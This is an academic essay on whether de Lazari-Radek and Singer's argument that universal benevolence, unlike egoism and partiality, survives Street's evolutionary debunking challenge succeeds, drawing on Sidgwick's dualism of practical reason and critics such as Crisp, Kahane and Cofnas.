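# Does Universal Benevolence Survive Evolutionary Debunking? De Lazari-Radek and Singer's Reply to Street

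## Sidgwick's unresolved conflict and Street's evolutionary challenge

An evolutionary debunking argument aims to show that a belief is unjustified because it comes from natural selection, which does not track the truth of such beliefs. Moral beliefs are the usual target. For example, most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and evolutionary biology can explain why they would think so whether or not it is true. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) accept, in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, that such arguments undermine much of ordinary morality. But they hold that these arguments do not undermine one principle, that everyone's good counts equally. Both are utilitarians, so this exemption supports their own view. Their article appeared in *Ethics* (volume 123, pages 9–31), and they revised it as chapter 7 of their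 book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also use evolution to argue against egoism. They say that belief in equal concern for everyone comes from reason, whereas natural selection explains egoism's appeal. If they are right, they have resolved the conflict between the two views that Sidgwick could not.

### The dualism of practical reason

Henry Sidgwick, who taught at Cambridge, published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and revised it for the rest of his life. The standard text is the posthumous seventh edition (Sidgwick, 1907). He looked for moral axioms that were clearly stated, self-evident on reflection, consistent with one another and acceptable to other competent judges. The familiar rules about promises, gratitude and truth-telling failed these tests because each was vague or had many exceptions, but a few very abstract principles passed.

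One was universal benevolence, the principle that each person is bound to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where it is smaller or less certain. The principle leaves open what a person's good consists in. Sidgwick thought it was pleasure, or more exactly desirable states of consciousness. Combining that view with universal benevolence gives classical utilitarianism.

Egoism is the view that a person has reason to promote only their own good. It is a claim about reasons and does not imply that people behave selfishly. It also differs from partiality, which means giving extra weight to one's own good or to that of family, friends or group. A father who would save his daughter before two strangers is partial, but according to egoism, her welfare gives him a reason to act only so far as it adds to his own.

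Suppose a traveller on a night train has one painkiller left. It would spare her an hour of headache, or spare the stranger opposite ten hours of equally bad pain. She will never see him again, nobody is watching, and she would feel neither a glow from giving nor guilt from keeping. On egoism she has reason only to take the tablet herself. On universal benevolence she ought to hand it over. (The exception matters: if the tablet had only a one-in-twenty chance of working on him, his expected relief would be half an hour, and she ought to keep it.)

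Sidgwick argued against the egoist that if my happiness is good, the equal happiness of anyone else must be equally good, since nothing about its being mine makes it better. This works against an egoist who claims that his happiness is good from an impartial standpoint. But an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness has made no such claim, so he has not contradicted himself. Sidgwick took the difference between one person and another to be real and fundamental, and he saw no way to prove that it should not matter to a person's ultimate aims. Egoism and universal benevolence therefore seemed to him equally rational, a conflict known as the dualism of practical reason.

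The dualism would be harmless if the two principles always recommended the same acts. Sidgwick considered the legal and social penalties for wrongdoing, along with the pains and satisfactions of conscience, and concluded that even together they do not make duty and happiness coincide completely. A just God who repaid sacrifices in another life would make them coincide, but Sidgwick had lost his childhood Anglican faith. Bart Schultz, reviewing *The Point of View of the Universe*, connects the problem with the years Sidgwick spent on psychical research, hoping to find evidence for a more rational form of religion.

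Sidgwick ended the first edition of the *Methods* in something close to despair, remarking that without such a belief "the Cosmos of Duty is thus really reduced to a Chaos". Critics objected to the chapter, and in the preface to the second edition of 1877 he explained that he had cut most of the final paragraph but thought the main discussion indispensable. His later wording is calmer, but he concedes as much. In a passage quoted in Lillehammer's *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, he writes that where the principles conflict, practical reason "would cease to be a motive on either side", and the stronger non-rational impulses would decide. Sidgwick did not infer that people should abandon morality, but he had wanted to make it fully rational and, by his own account, had failed. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think he was right to be troubled; Schultz quotes their warning that the dualism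 could "bring down the entire structure" of ethics.

### What a debunking argument can show

Evolution comes in as a possible tie-breaker. If one of the two principles owes its appeal to a process that has nothing to do with truth, the tie is off. An argument to that effect needs two premises:

1. *Causal premise:* people hold the belief because of X.
2. *Epistemic premise:* X is not a truth-tracking process, meaning one that tends to produce beliefs because they are true.
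3. *Conclusion:* the belief is unjustified, unless it has support from somewhere else.

Crisp (2025) gives the stock example in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an essay with the same title as the 2012 article. The conviction that incest is wrong may have arisen because pairing between families promoted social stability and reduced genetic disorders. If so, the strength of the conviction is poor evidence that incest is wrong in cases where neither social stability nor genetic disorders are at issue.

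The causal premise cannot undermine a belief by itself, because every belief has causes, including the belief that 7 + 5 = 12. Even when both premises hold, the conclusion is about whether the belief is justified, not whether it is true. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, imagines followers of a cult who discover that they admire their leader only because they were brainwashed. They no longer have any reason to think he is great, but he might, by luck, be great. Kahane complains that de Lazari-Radek and Singer sometimes forget this and write as if an evolutionary explanation could refute a principle. Even a fully successful debunking of egoism would only remove the intuitive support that Sidgwick thought it had, and egoism could still be true.

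### Street's dilemma

De Lazari-Radek and Singer practise selective debunking, applying the evolutionary argument to some moral beliefs and exempting others. They are answering Street (2006), who exempts none. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* argues that moral realists cannot accommodate what biology says about the origin of human values. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are. Street's own target is wider and includes all claims about what is good or what anyone has reason to do. She also defines realism fairly strictly. Someone who thinks that a person's values can be mistaken, but only by the standard of what that person would value after full reflection, counts as an antirealist, because the standard still depends on attitudes.

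Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. She lists judgements found across times and cultures: that if something promotes one's survival, that is a reason in favour of it, that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return good treatment. It would not be illogical to hold opposite judgements, such as that if something endangers one's life, that is a reason in favour of it, or that one should repay kindness with harm. But creatures with such values would have left few descendants. Kin selection explains the judgements about family, since relatives share genes, and reciprocal altruism explains the ones about returning favours.

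Street thinks selection shaped our reflective judgements indirectly, by acting on an older, wordless tendency to feel that a situation calls for a response. Chimpanzees seem to have this tendency towards those who groom them or share food. Reflective judgements came later and built on such tendencies. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that circumstances called for killing other males' young, and females might not hold it against them. If humans had evolved like social insects, they might value their own survival only for its use to the community. Street admits that the details are speculative and makes her argument conditional on the outline being right. That assumption seems safe for the judgements on her list, but it is less clear how far it holds for more abstract principles.

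The realist must explain how these selective pressures relate to the moral truths that are supposed to hold independently of us, and Street allows two answers.

Suppose first that there is no relation. Then forming values under the influence of selection is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive by chance, but the chance is tiny because so many different values are logically possible. The realist would have to conclude that most of our value judgements are probably wrong. One reply is that people can reflect on their inherited attitudes, criticise them and drop some. Street grants that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she denies that it helps here. She argues that reflecting on a value means testing it against other values, so if our original values are contaminated, the values we test them against are too. Much of the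 later dispute is about this step. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that reason can deliver at least one moral belief that was never among the contaminated values.

The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, as it favoured those who noticed predators. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with the "adaptive link" account. On the latter, value judgements spread because they connected circumstances with useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Ancestors who judged that they should look after their young looked after them, and so had more surviving young. This explanation does not depend on the judgement being true.

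Street thinks the second hypothesis is much better. It posits less. It is also clearer, because it is obvious why failing to notice a fire is dangerous, but not why failing to notice a moral truth would be, since the moral truths most of her opponents believe in have no physical effects. And it explains cases that the tracking account handles badly. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Selection readily explains this tendency, but few realists would want to say that it arose because it is correct. Some realists identify moral facts with ordinary natural facts, which could affect survival. Street grants that they have more room to defend a tracking account, but she thinks they still have to explain how anyone came to identify the right natural facts as the moral ones.

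Street rejects moral scepticism. She finds it far-fetched that most of our value judgements are wrong, and she uses this to discredit the realism that leads to that conclusion. On her own view, creatures came to value things because valuing them helped them survive, and what is valuable depends on those attitudes and on how they stand up to scrutiny in the light of one another. She can therefore say that breaking one's bones is bad and that it is no coincidence that we think so. Her view avoids scepticism by giving up objective moral truth, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer are not prepared to do.

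### Darwin's bees

After setting out Street's dilemma, de Lazari-Radek and Singer turn to a Victorian version of the argument that also used social insects. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the conditions of a beehive, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The writer Frances Power Cobbe was appalled, because she thought a conscience that accidental would have no authority. Sidgwick, who reviewed her book in 1872, was unworried: "a superior bee, we may feel sure, would aspire to a milder solution" to the problem of population. Darwin was less sure, and in a later edition he pointed to the many human societies that practised female infanticide.

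Darwin's reply is a fair objection to easy optimism about progress, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer's use of the bees, as Crisp reports it, does not depend on such optimism. Darwin's example may well cast doubt on particular rules about brothers and daughters, since those vary with a species' way of life. It does not obviously undermine a principle as abstract as concern for the good of all, which a reasoning bee could use to criticise the customs of the hive.

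In an 1876 article in the journal *Mind*, Sidgwick declared that the theory of evolution had "little or no bearing upon ethics". All moral principles have a history, he argued, so having one cannot distinguish the true from the false. Anyone who distrusted every faculty with a history would also have to distrust higher mathematics and the reasoning behind the distrust itself. Lillehammer, who sets out the passage, thinks it misses the modern worry, which is that a slightly different development would have produced very different moral beliefs, not merely that moral beliefs developed over time.

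Kahane likewise doubts that Sidgwick anticipated the current debate to the extent that de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest. Modern debunkers agree that a belief's causal history is not enough to discredit it, so their argument depends on the further premise that the process that produced the belief is not truth-tracking. Kahane also notes that Sidgwick discusses Herbert Spencer's evolutionary account of pleasure and pain without asking whether it threatens the belief that pain is bad. Kahane's doubt is reasonable, but a sentence from a later paper by Sidgwick, which Lillehammer records in a footnote, counts slightly against it. Sidgwick says there that to discredit an apparently self-evident proposition by its origin, one must show from experience that such origins more often yield false beliefs than true ones. This is close to the debunkers' epistemic premise. Sidgwick added that he could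 not recall anyone systematically attempting to show this, and he did not attempt it himself.

### Singer's change of mind

Singer has not always believed in objective moral truth. In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) argued that reasoning leads people to see their own interests as no more important than the similar interests of others. But he also agreed with the philosopher J. L. Mackie that objective values are too "queer" to accept. He still hoped to reach utilitarianism by treating all rival moral principles as mere preferences and satisfying as many preferences as possible.

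Singer gave up the argument in a 2011 afterword. It is a fact that a person's interests are one set among many, but the claim that they are *no more important* than other people's is normative. If normative claims cannot be true, this one cannot be either, and there is no basis left for saying that anyone ought to maximise the satisfaction of preferences. He now thought that denying objective truth led to scepticism about what anyone ought to do.

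Derek Parfit, whose *On What Matters* came out in 2011, persuaded Singer that there was an alternative. Mackie had found it baffling that a mere fact could move anyone who recognised it, regardless of what they wanted. Parfit replied that this confuses normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, with motivating reasons, which move an agent to do it. Singer gives the example of a man who notices the first signs of toothache just before leaving for a month on an island with no dentist. He dislikes any discomfort today so much that the thought of next week's agony does not move him, but he still has a reason to see the dentist before he goes.

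Singer wrote that if there are reasons of this kind, we may hope to distinguish our evolved emotional responses from the reasons that all rational sentient beings would have, even if they had evolved in circumstances quite unlike ours.

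## The argument that universal benevolence comes from reason, not natural selection

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's case for exempting universal benevolence from Street's challenge runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection explains most ordinary moral beliefs whether or not they are true, so those beliefs are unjustified unless something else supports them.
2. A creature that gave strangers' good as much weight as its own would tend to leave fewer descendants, so selection does not directly explain belief in universal benevolence.
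3. Selection did favour the ability to reason, and that ability came as a whole. It also gives people access to truths that are useless for survival, such as those of higher mathematics.
4. No other process that fails to track truth plausibly explains the belief.
5. So the best explanation is that people who reflect carefully grasp, by reason, that the principle is true.

Since the last step is an inference to the best explanation, a good enough rival explanation would defeat it. In an unpublished draft, Davies (2015) finds the appeal to rational insight vague and thinks the argument's real strength is the lack of a convincing alternative.

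De Lazari-Radek and Singer also propose three tests for a moral intuition. One that passes all of them is, they hold, as reliable as an intuition can be:

- Careful reflection leads to the conviction that it is self-evident.
- Other careful thinkers have independently come to agree.
- There is no plausible explanation of it as the outcome of evolution or of some other process that does not track truth.

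The first two requirements resemble Sidgwick's own, and the third is new. De Lazari-Radek and Singer consider an intuition that fails it less reliable than one that passes. They cite versions of the Golden Rule in several religious traditions as evidence of independent agreement. They do not claim that universal benevolence is the only principle that could pass.

### Strangers and fitness

The kin selection and reciprocal altruism that Street invokes do not explain concern for a stranger from whom one can expect nothing. Group selection, if it happened, does not explain it either, because it would favour concern for one's own group. Singer and de Lazari-Radek add in their reply to critics, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), that humans and their primate ancestors spent most of their history in face-to-face groups of typically no more than 200. They would expect evolution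 to produce concern within such groups and none for outsiders who were not potential partners.

Some people who reject other parts of the argument support this premise. According to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Crisp accepts that universal benevolence survives Street's kind of debunking, although he thinks egoism does too. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism*, Pellegrino (2017) independently names impartiality as a principle that resists evolutionary explanation.

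Brad Hooker objected that some common-sense principles also resist evolutionary explanation. Most people think that, other things being equal, one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one. Natural selection would be unlikely to favour this principle. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that it follows from universal benevolence, which always prefers the larger benefit. To find a principle that does not, Hooker would have to add a stranger who would gain even more and still put the old relative first. They suggest that upbringing could explain that preference, since people learn morality from their parents and elders, and it would not be surprising if those lessons favoured older people.

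The premise has a gap, because it concerns only creatures that act on the principle. A woman can sincerely believe in universal benevolence while spending nearly everything she has on her own children, in which case the belief does very little to reduce her number of descendants. So the premise gives a good reason to think that selection did not produce the belief directly, but it does not show that the belief would be hard to acquire in some other way.

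### The analogy with mathematics

The ability to follow a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not help our ancestors have more children, yet people can do such mathematics. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's explanation is that reason "comes as a package that could not be economically divided by evolutionary pressures" (quoted in Hauskeller 2015, *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*). Planning hunts and drawing inferences from tracks helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The same abilities also let them notice that their reasons for some of their conduct were arbitrary, even when noticing this gave them no such advantage.

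Davies, though a critic, thinks this part is reasonable. Selection produces traits that work well enough, even if better ones are possible. A mind that could reach only the useful truths might do better than ours, but it would be hard to evolve, especially since different truths are useful at different times.

Street anticipated that realists would treat moral insight as a by-product, a trait that was not itself selected for but comes with one that was. She asks how the ability that selection favoured is related to the grasp of moral truth. The realist might say that the favoured ability already included some such grasp, but Street finds this implausible. If it did not, an ability that evolved for reasons unconnected with moral truth happened to be able to find it, which would be a remarkable coincidence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the two are connected, because the general power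 of reasoning that selection favoured is the same one that lets us grasp moral truth.

Hauskeller objects that even if selection did not directly produce a belief, it does not follow that people hold the belief because it is true. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, that already explains why people hold it, and adding that the belief is true explains nothing more. The package hypothesis shows how humans could have come to grasp moral truths, if there are any, but it does not show that they have.

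In reply to Crisp's point that evolution does not make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12, Singer and de Lazari-Radek say that a capacity for mathematics that did not track truth would not have helped our ancestors survive. They add, following Street, that true moral principles brought no such advantage. They mean this as a defence of debunking, but it also weakens their own analogy between mathematics and morality. Aubé Beaudoin (2015) explains in *La réponse naturelle* that abstract mathematics extends basic abilities, such as counting, that were useful because they got things right. By contrast, nothing in de Lazari-Radek and Singer's account of how reason evolved depends on anyone having answered a moral question correctly.

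For this reason Aubé Beaudoin thinks that de Lazari-Radek and Singer have misdescribed their own position. They say they accept a relation between evolution and moral truth, but he places them with the realists who deny one, and argues that they rely on luck. One coincidence, which Street raised, is that a process insensitive to moral truth produced a faculty able to discover it. Another is that many of the moral judgements people accept after reflection would also have helped their ancestors reproduce. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can escape the second coincidence, since they reject many of those judgements. But he argues that it then reappears between evolution and the *concepts* of morality. Selection gave humans dispositions to altruism, fairness, reciprocity and blame, which look very much like the raw material of ethics, yet de Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that these dispositions contribute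 nothing to the truth about ethics and mostly lead us away from it.

The charge about concepts seems the weaker of the two, since evolved sympathy might explain why humans think about other people's good at all, while reason settles how much that good matters. The older charge is harder to answer. Crisp reports the reply that if universal benevolence is true and knowable by reflection alone, we should expect rational beings to converge on it, so there is no coincidence. That reply is fair, but it assumes that ethics, like mathematics, can be known by reflection alone, which is the point in dispute.

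If evolution discredits our partial altruism, a realist cannot avoid the problem by extending that altruism consistently to everyone. The realist might reason that we care about our children and friends, notice that the line between them and everyone else is arbitrary, and so extend our concern. Kahane gives an example against this reasoning in a 2011 paper on debunking. A man feels compelled to count every blade of grass in his back garden. Someone points out that nothing is special about his garden, so he ought to count all the grass on earth. The reasoning is consistent, but the conclusion is no better supported than the compulsion it started from.

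According to Aubé Beaudoin, de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept the point. They deny that universal benevolence is an extension of anything, and say that a rational being could see its truth without starting from an inherited concern for others. Their argument therefore depends heavily on universal benevolence being self-evident.

### Sidgwick's two axioms

Sidgwick derived universal benevolence from two axioms, each of which he thought self-evident:

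1. From the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's.
2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, and not just at some part of it.

The second axiom is not enough, because someone might suppose that his own good is the only good to aim at. The first axiom rules this out, since it holds that an equal good belonging to anyone else is as important as his own. Aiming at good generally therefore requires universal benevolence, which means aiming at everyone's good and giving another person's good less weight only when it is smaller or less certain.

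Davies points out that the first axiom has two readings. Everyone's good might matter equally because it all has the same positive value, or because none of it matters at all ("the universe doesn't care"). He finds the axiom persuasive only on the second reading, and on that reading the derivation fails. If neither the traveller's headache nor the stranger's has any importance from the point of view of the universe, she can't work out what to do with her one painkiller from the instruction to aim at good generally.

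A defender could reply that a person's good simply is the part of the general good located in that person. Davies sees no reason to grant this, because something can serve my interests without it being objectively good that they are served. He adds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot treat the connection as obvious, because they themselves say that without the first axiom we could take our own good to be the general good. Someone who did that would recognise that things are good for other people and still leave those things out of the general good. If that makes sense, it is not clear why leaving out one's own good as well would be absurd.

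This seems right as a criticism of the derivation. Even if one person's good matters as much as another's, it doesn't follow that either matters at all. De Lazari-Radek and Singer have a separate argument that could fill this gap. It uses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, though he minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. He would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday over one with anaesthetic on Wednesday if the Wednesday appointment were slightly less convenient. If he is making a mistake, his agony matters whatever he now wants, and by the first axiom so does everyone else's. But Davies replies that this argument relies on a broader realism about value, which is what Street's dilemma attacks. Kahane raises a related worry that an argument strong enough to debunk partiality would also debunk the belief that suffering is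 bad.

It is also unclear how much weight to give the conviction that a moral belief is self-evident. Cofnas (2020), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, recalls that Kant thought the wrongness of masturbation "occurs to everyone immediately, with the thought of it". Cofnas borrows an explanation of such feelings from the philosopher Richard Joyce. The rewards of moral behaviour, such as a good reputation, are often distant and easy to overlook, so people who experienced moral rules as simply binding would have been less tempted to break them for immediate gain. If so, almost any moral belief will look self-evident once a person has adopted it.

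Drawing on Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Aubé Beaudoin adds that a belief needs independent confirmation when the believer is partial, when others disagree, when emotion may be involved, when the circumstances encourage illusions, or when its origin is doubtful. Moral beliefs are especially prone to these problems. Some intuitionists answer that a self-evident belief can also have independent support. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's tests fit that answer because they require more than conviction, but much then depends on the third test.

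### Rival explanations of the belief

Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, examines the emotional sources of benevolence. If feeling rather than reason makes the principle of universal benevolence attractive, a debunker can treat it much as de Lazari-Radek and Singer treat egoism. But sympathy is usually strongest for people close to us, so a debunker has to explain how it led to a principle that gives everyone equal weight.

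Luco (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence*, explains the spread of concern for strangers and animals by the psychological biases that affect which ideas people pick up from one another. Luco's examples include human rights law, democracy and the protection of animals. But Luco's "extended benevolence" means treating everyone's good as having *some* moral significance, which a person can do while still putting her own child first. Luco also follows Darwin in giving reason a part in the process. Darwin thought that as tribes merged, "the simplest reason" would tell people to extend their sympathies to the whole nation, after which only "an artificial barrier" separated them from the rest of humanity. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could accept much of that.

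Cofnas aims at universal benevolence itself, and his explanation has four ingredients.

Cofnas starts with empathy, which evolved because it led our ancestors to help relatives and partners in cooperation. He adds self-interest, which needs no special explanation. The third ingredient is consistency reasoning. When people notice that they have judged two similar cases differently, they look for a relevant difference, and if they cannot find one that feels right, they revise one of the judgements. On the psychological model he uses, quick emotional reactions determine which differences feel right, so the process can be no more reliable than those reactions. He cites the man counting grass here. The last ingredient is a response to danger. People draw sharper lines between their own group and outsiders when disease, scarcity or violence threatens them, and become more tolerant when they are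 safe.

Cofnas then applies these to Britain in the late eighteenth century, where Jeremy Bentham formulated the principle of utility. Victory in the Seven Years' War in 1763 left the country secure behind its navy, and it was growing rich. Trade gave people a selfish reason to want foreigners alive. Cofnas thinks that sympathies widened as a result, while slavery, colonial rule and cruelty to animals continued, so thoughtful people found their judgements clashing. Some resolved the clash by opposing slavery, while others defended colonialism by claiming that the colonised were less rational.

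As sympathy widened, it also extended to animals, and philosophers had to explain why humans should count for more. Bentham could not appeal to souls because he had rejected traditional Christianity. He could not appeal to rationality either, because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. The capacity to suffer was a criterion that fit these wider sympathies. It led easily to the view that pleasure is good and pain is bad wherever they occur, and so to a utilitarian version of universal benevolence.

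Cofnas's historical account is plausible in outline but thin in places. He admits that Bentham wrote at the height of the slave trade and that commerce often came with violence. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern for all people during the Warring States period, when life was not safe. Cofnas explains Mozi's view differently, by his belief that Heaven cares for everyone alike. A realist could also accept most of the British story as an account of why people began to ask whether species mattered. Bentham's comparison of the horse and the baby looks like an argument, which can be judged on its merits. Cofnas would answer that it persuades only those who already feel for animals. He has not shown this, nor have de Lazari-Radek and Singer shown that it persuades anyone else.

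### Whether a possible explanation is enough

Cofnas offers a "how-possibly" explanation, which combines well-supported generalisations with guesses about the circumstances in which they operated. He does not claim to have shown that the belief actually arose this way, and he thinks nearly all explanations of moral beliefs, including Street's, are of the same kind. Against her example of the lions, he argues that even if men had an urge to kill their stepchildren, society might forbid the killing, because the children, their mothers and their biological fathers would all object. There is some evidence that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants, so humans may have inherited such an impulse, yet no society permits acting on it.

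He therefore poses a dilemma for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. If speculative explanations cannot debunk a belief, they have not debunked common-sense morality. If they can, a plausible speculative explanation of universal benevolence will debunk that too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's answer to Hooker illustrates the problem, because their suggestion that parents slant the morality they teach is also speculative.

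Cofnas thinks that a speculative explanation of a belief can debunk it, and compares moral intuitions with near-death experiences. Scientists do not know exactly why some people close to death have visions of an afterlife, but there are plausible neurological explanations. Cofnas thinks these are enough to make it unjustified to believe in an afterlife because of such a vision. His general rule is that we should not posit a radically new kind of thing, which we cannot check independently, to explain a belief that known causes could explain. This rule counts only against realists who think that moral facts are something beyond natural facts.

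The philosopher William FitzPatrick, whom Cofnas quotes, thinks arguments like this beg the question. An explanation without moral facts is a rival to the realist's explanation, and it debunks the belief only if it is correct. Its simplicity does not show that it is correct, because simplicity is a virtue "only where the world is obligingly austere", and whether the world contains moral facts is the point at issue. Cofnas replies that anyone who claims that more things exist must give a reason. We can check our beliefs about gravity or the past against many other things we know, but he thinks we have only the intuition to support these moral facts.

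FitzPatrick is right that showing how a belief could have arisen does not show how it did. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer cannot easily use his defence, because their third test requires that there be no *plausible* debunking explanation, and a plausible explanation need not be correct. They could make the test easier to pass by counting only established explanations, but they would then lose much of their case against common-sense morality, for the reason Cofnas gives. Their best reply is probably to compare degrees of plausibility. In 2016 Singer and de Lazari-Radek called their argument "persuasive but not decisive", and claimed only that universal benevolence is *less likely* than egoism or favouritism towards kin to have an explanation that does not track truth.

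## Whether evolution discredits egoism but not the belief that pain is bad

De Lazari-Radek and Singer need this comparison to settle Sidgwick's conflict between egoism and universal benevolence. Hooker (2016) describes their method in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*. When two widely shared intuitions conflict and only one can be explained by a process that does not track truth, we have good reason to prefer the other. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think natural selection explains why egoism and partiality seem right but not why universal benevolence does, so they side with benevolence. Schultz considers this their most significant revision of Sidgwick.

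### Egoism and kin altruism

Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, objects that selection favours something like kin altruism rather than egoism. Kin altruism is a willingness to make sacrifices for relatives because they carry many of the same genes. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not die to save one brother, but would die for two brothers or eight cousins. Full siblings share on average half their genes and first cousins an eighth, so two siblings (2 × ½) or eight cousins (8 × ⅛) together carry as many copies of a person's genes as that person does. Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out that a rule of spreading one's genes as widely as possible would only permit the sacrifice at these numbers, but would require it for three siblings or nine cousins.

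Suppose a woman can save three people by giving up her own life, and all four have equally good lives ahead of them and the same chance of having children.

| Principle | To save three siblings | To save three strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism | Live, unless losing them would make her life not worth living | Live |
| Kin altruism | Die, since 3 × ½ is more than 1 | Live |
| Universal benevolence | Die, since three lives contain more good than one | Die, for the same reason |

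Egoism conflicts with kin altruism in the case of the siblings, and universal benevolence conflicts with it in the case of the strangers. As Crisp points out, neither principle is closer than the other to what selection favours in these cases.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer in their book that in ordinary life egoism is much closer to what spreads one's genes. The best way to do that is usually to live long, find a mate, have children and acquire resources and status. In a passage that Hooker quotes, they say that most of this "looks remarkably similar to what an egoist would do anyway". Crisp replies that it looks similar to us because selection has already made us love our children. If our ancestors had cared only about themselves, he argues, they would have had little reason to go through childbirth and years of child-rearing, and a war of all against all would have wiped out the species.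 If anything, he thinks, universal benevolence would have had more survival value, especially since the people our ancestors could help most were usually their own children.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek respond, as parents, that children have enriched their lives and that any normal parent would make large sacrifices for them. This doesn't answer Crisp's question, because he was asking about ancestors who lacked that love. They make a better argument when they concede that egoism is not the principle selection would favour, but say that pursuing one's own interests usually increases fitness. Even when those interests conflict with a relative's, it is hard to say which choice is better for one's genes, since a woman who saves herself may have more children or help her siblings later. Making sacrifices to help strangers, by contrast, seldom increases fitness.

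That seems right about behaviour, but the argument is meant to debunk a belief. Kahane points out that universal benevolence also implies that I have a reason to promote my own good. Egoism adds that I have *no other* reasons, and selection does not obviously explain why anyone would believe that. Selection may better explain why most people reject it, since a thoroughgoing egoist would have done badly in our ancestors' small, close-knit communities.

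Hooker adds that an evolutionary explanation has to compare a trait with its rivals. Selection would favour egoism over universal benevolence, but not over the belief that one should make sacrifices for one's descendants. He imagines Jack, a man too old to father more children, who can help his very elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. His mother would benefit by far the most. An egoist would say Jack should help himself, while selection would favour helping the daughter, who is the most likely to pass on his genes. Common-sense morality and universal benevolence both favour helping the mother, so Singer and de Lazari-Radek can answer as they did about the infertile relative, but that answer doesn't show that selection explains egoism.

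So the evolutionary argument works better against favouritism towards kin, or a moderate preference for oneself, than against egoism. This is awkward, because egoism was the principle Sidgwick could not dismiss. He had already denied that we self-evidently owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally. Crisp finds that denial "somewhat remarkable", and suspects that most people would reject such extreme impartiality if they thought about it properly.

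### Parfit's shipwreck

Sidgwick did not consider that egoism and universal benevolence might each supply reasons of varying strength. In *Conflicting Reasons*, Parfit (2016) holds that self-interested and impartial reasons can be compared, but only imprecisely. In his view, impartial reasons are often decisive, but people also often have sufficient self-interested reasons to do what makes things go worse.

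In Parfit's example, you can save either yourself or a stranger from a shipwreck, and the stranger would live longer. Suppose you have forty good years left and she has forty-five. Saving yourself makes the outcome only slightly worse, so he thinks you have only a weak moral reason not to do it, which cannot outweigh your strong reason to go on living.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek object to how he frames the choice. Considered impartially, the choice is between forty-five years of her life and forty of yours, and her reason to hope that you save her is the stronger one. The moral reason looks weak only from your standpoint. They admit that you do occupy that standpoint, which makes it harder to say that you should ignore it. But they think two arguments favour impartiality. One is their own, which they call persuasive but not decisive. The other is Parfit's, that if *when* a pain occurs makes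 no difference to how bad it is, an egoist needs to explain why it should matter *who* feels it. Parfit thinks both arguments have some force but neither is decisive. The only support Singer and de Lazari-Radek see for the other side is an intuition, which they have tried to debunk. They also suspect that people who share this intuition are thinking about motivating reasons. The prospect of drowning would move most of us far more than a stranger's five extra years, but that doesn't settle which reason is stronger.

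The evolutionary argument works better here than it did against egoism. Parfit's intuition is that one's own life counts for more, not that nothing else counts, and selection should produce a preference of that kind. Still, Singer and de Lazari-Radek had to qualify their book's claim that any form of the dualism undermines morality. Crisp described a version in which benevolence always outweighs self-interest except when someone would have to make a huge sacrifice to give trivial benefits to very many people who are already much better off. They agreed that this version would do morality no significant harm, but asked why benevolence should count for so much more than self-interest if self-interest counts at all.

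### Crisp's change of mind

In his 2025 essay, Crisp still maintains that egoism resists evolutionary debunking at least as well as universal benevolence does. He now doubts whether self-interest is rational, but mainly for reasons other than evolutionary debunking.

Crisp starts by comparing outcomes that differ in only one respect. If two acts would produce the same injustice but one would also produce more happiness, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier outcome. Now suppose that in one outcome I do better and an innocent stranger does worse, and in the other the reverse is true. Crisp is less sure that I have a reason to favour myself, and more open to a debunking argument, because the outcomes differ only in which person is me.

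He then imagines visiting two distant planets. On one, rational beings are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason. On the other, they are entirely unselfish, and will sacrifice their own good for others without caring whose good it is. The wasteful beings seem to him more open to the charge of irrationality. Many people would probably agree, but the example proves less than de Lazari-Radek and Singer need, because someone who gives her own good a little extra weight can also condemn waste and think the unselfish beings are making a smaller mistake.

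Crisp's other doubt is about personal identity. On a broadly Humean view, which Parfit defended in 1984, a person is a series of experiences connected by such things as memory and intention, rather than a soul. Parfit thought this made the difference between his life and other people's less deep. Crisp notes that an egoist can accept the Humean view and aim to make his own series as good as possible. But Crisp has come to find the Buddhist view more plausible, on which there are only moments of consciousness and no self that lasts through them. This view is a bigger problem for the egoist, because it makes it hard to say whose good he is supposed to promote.

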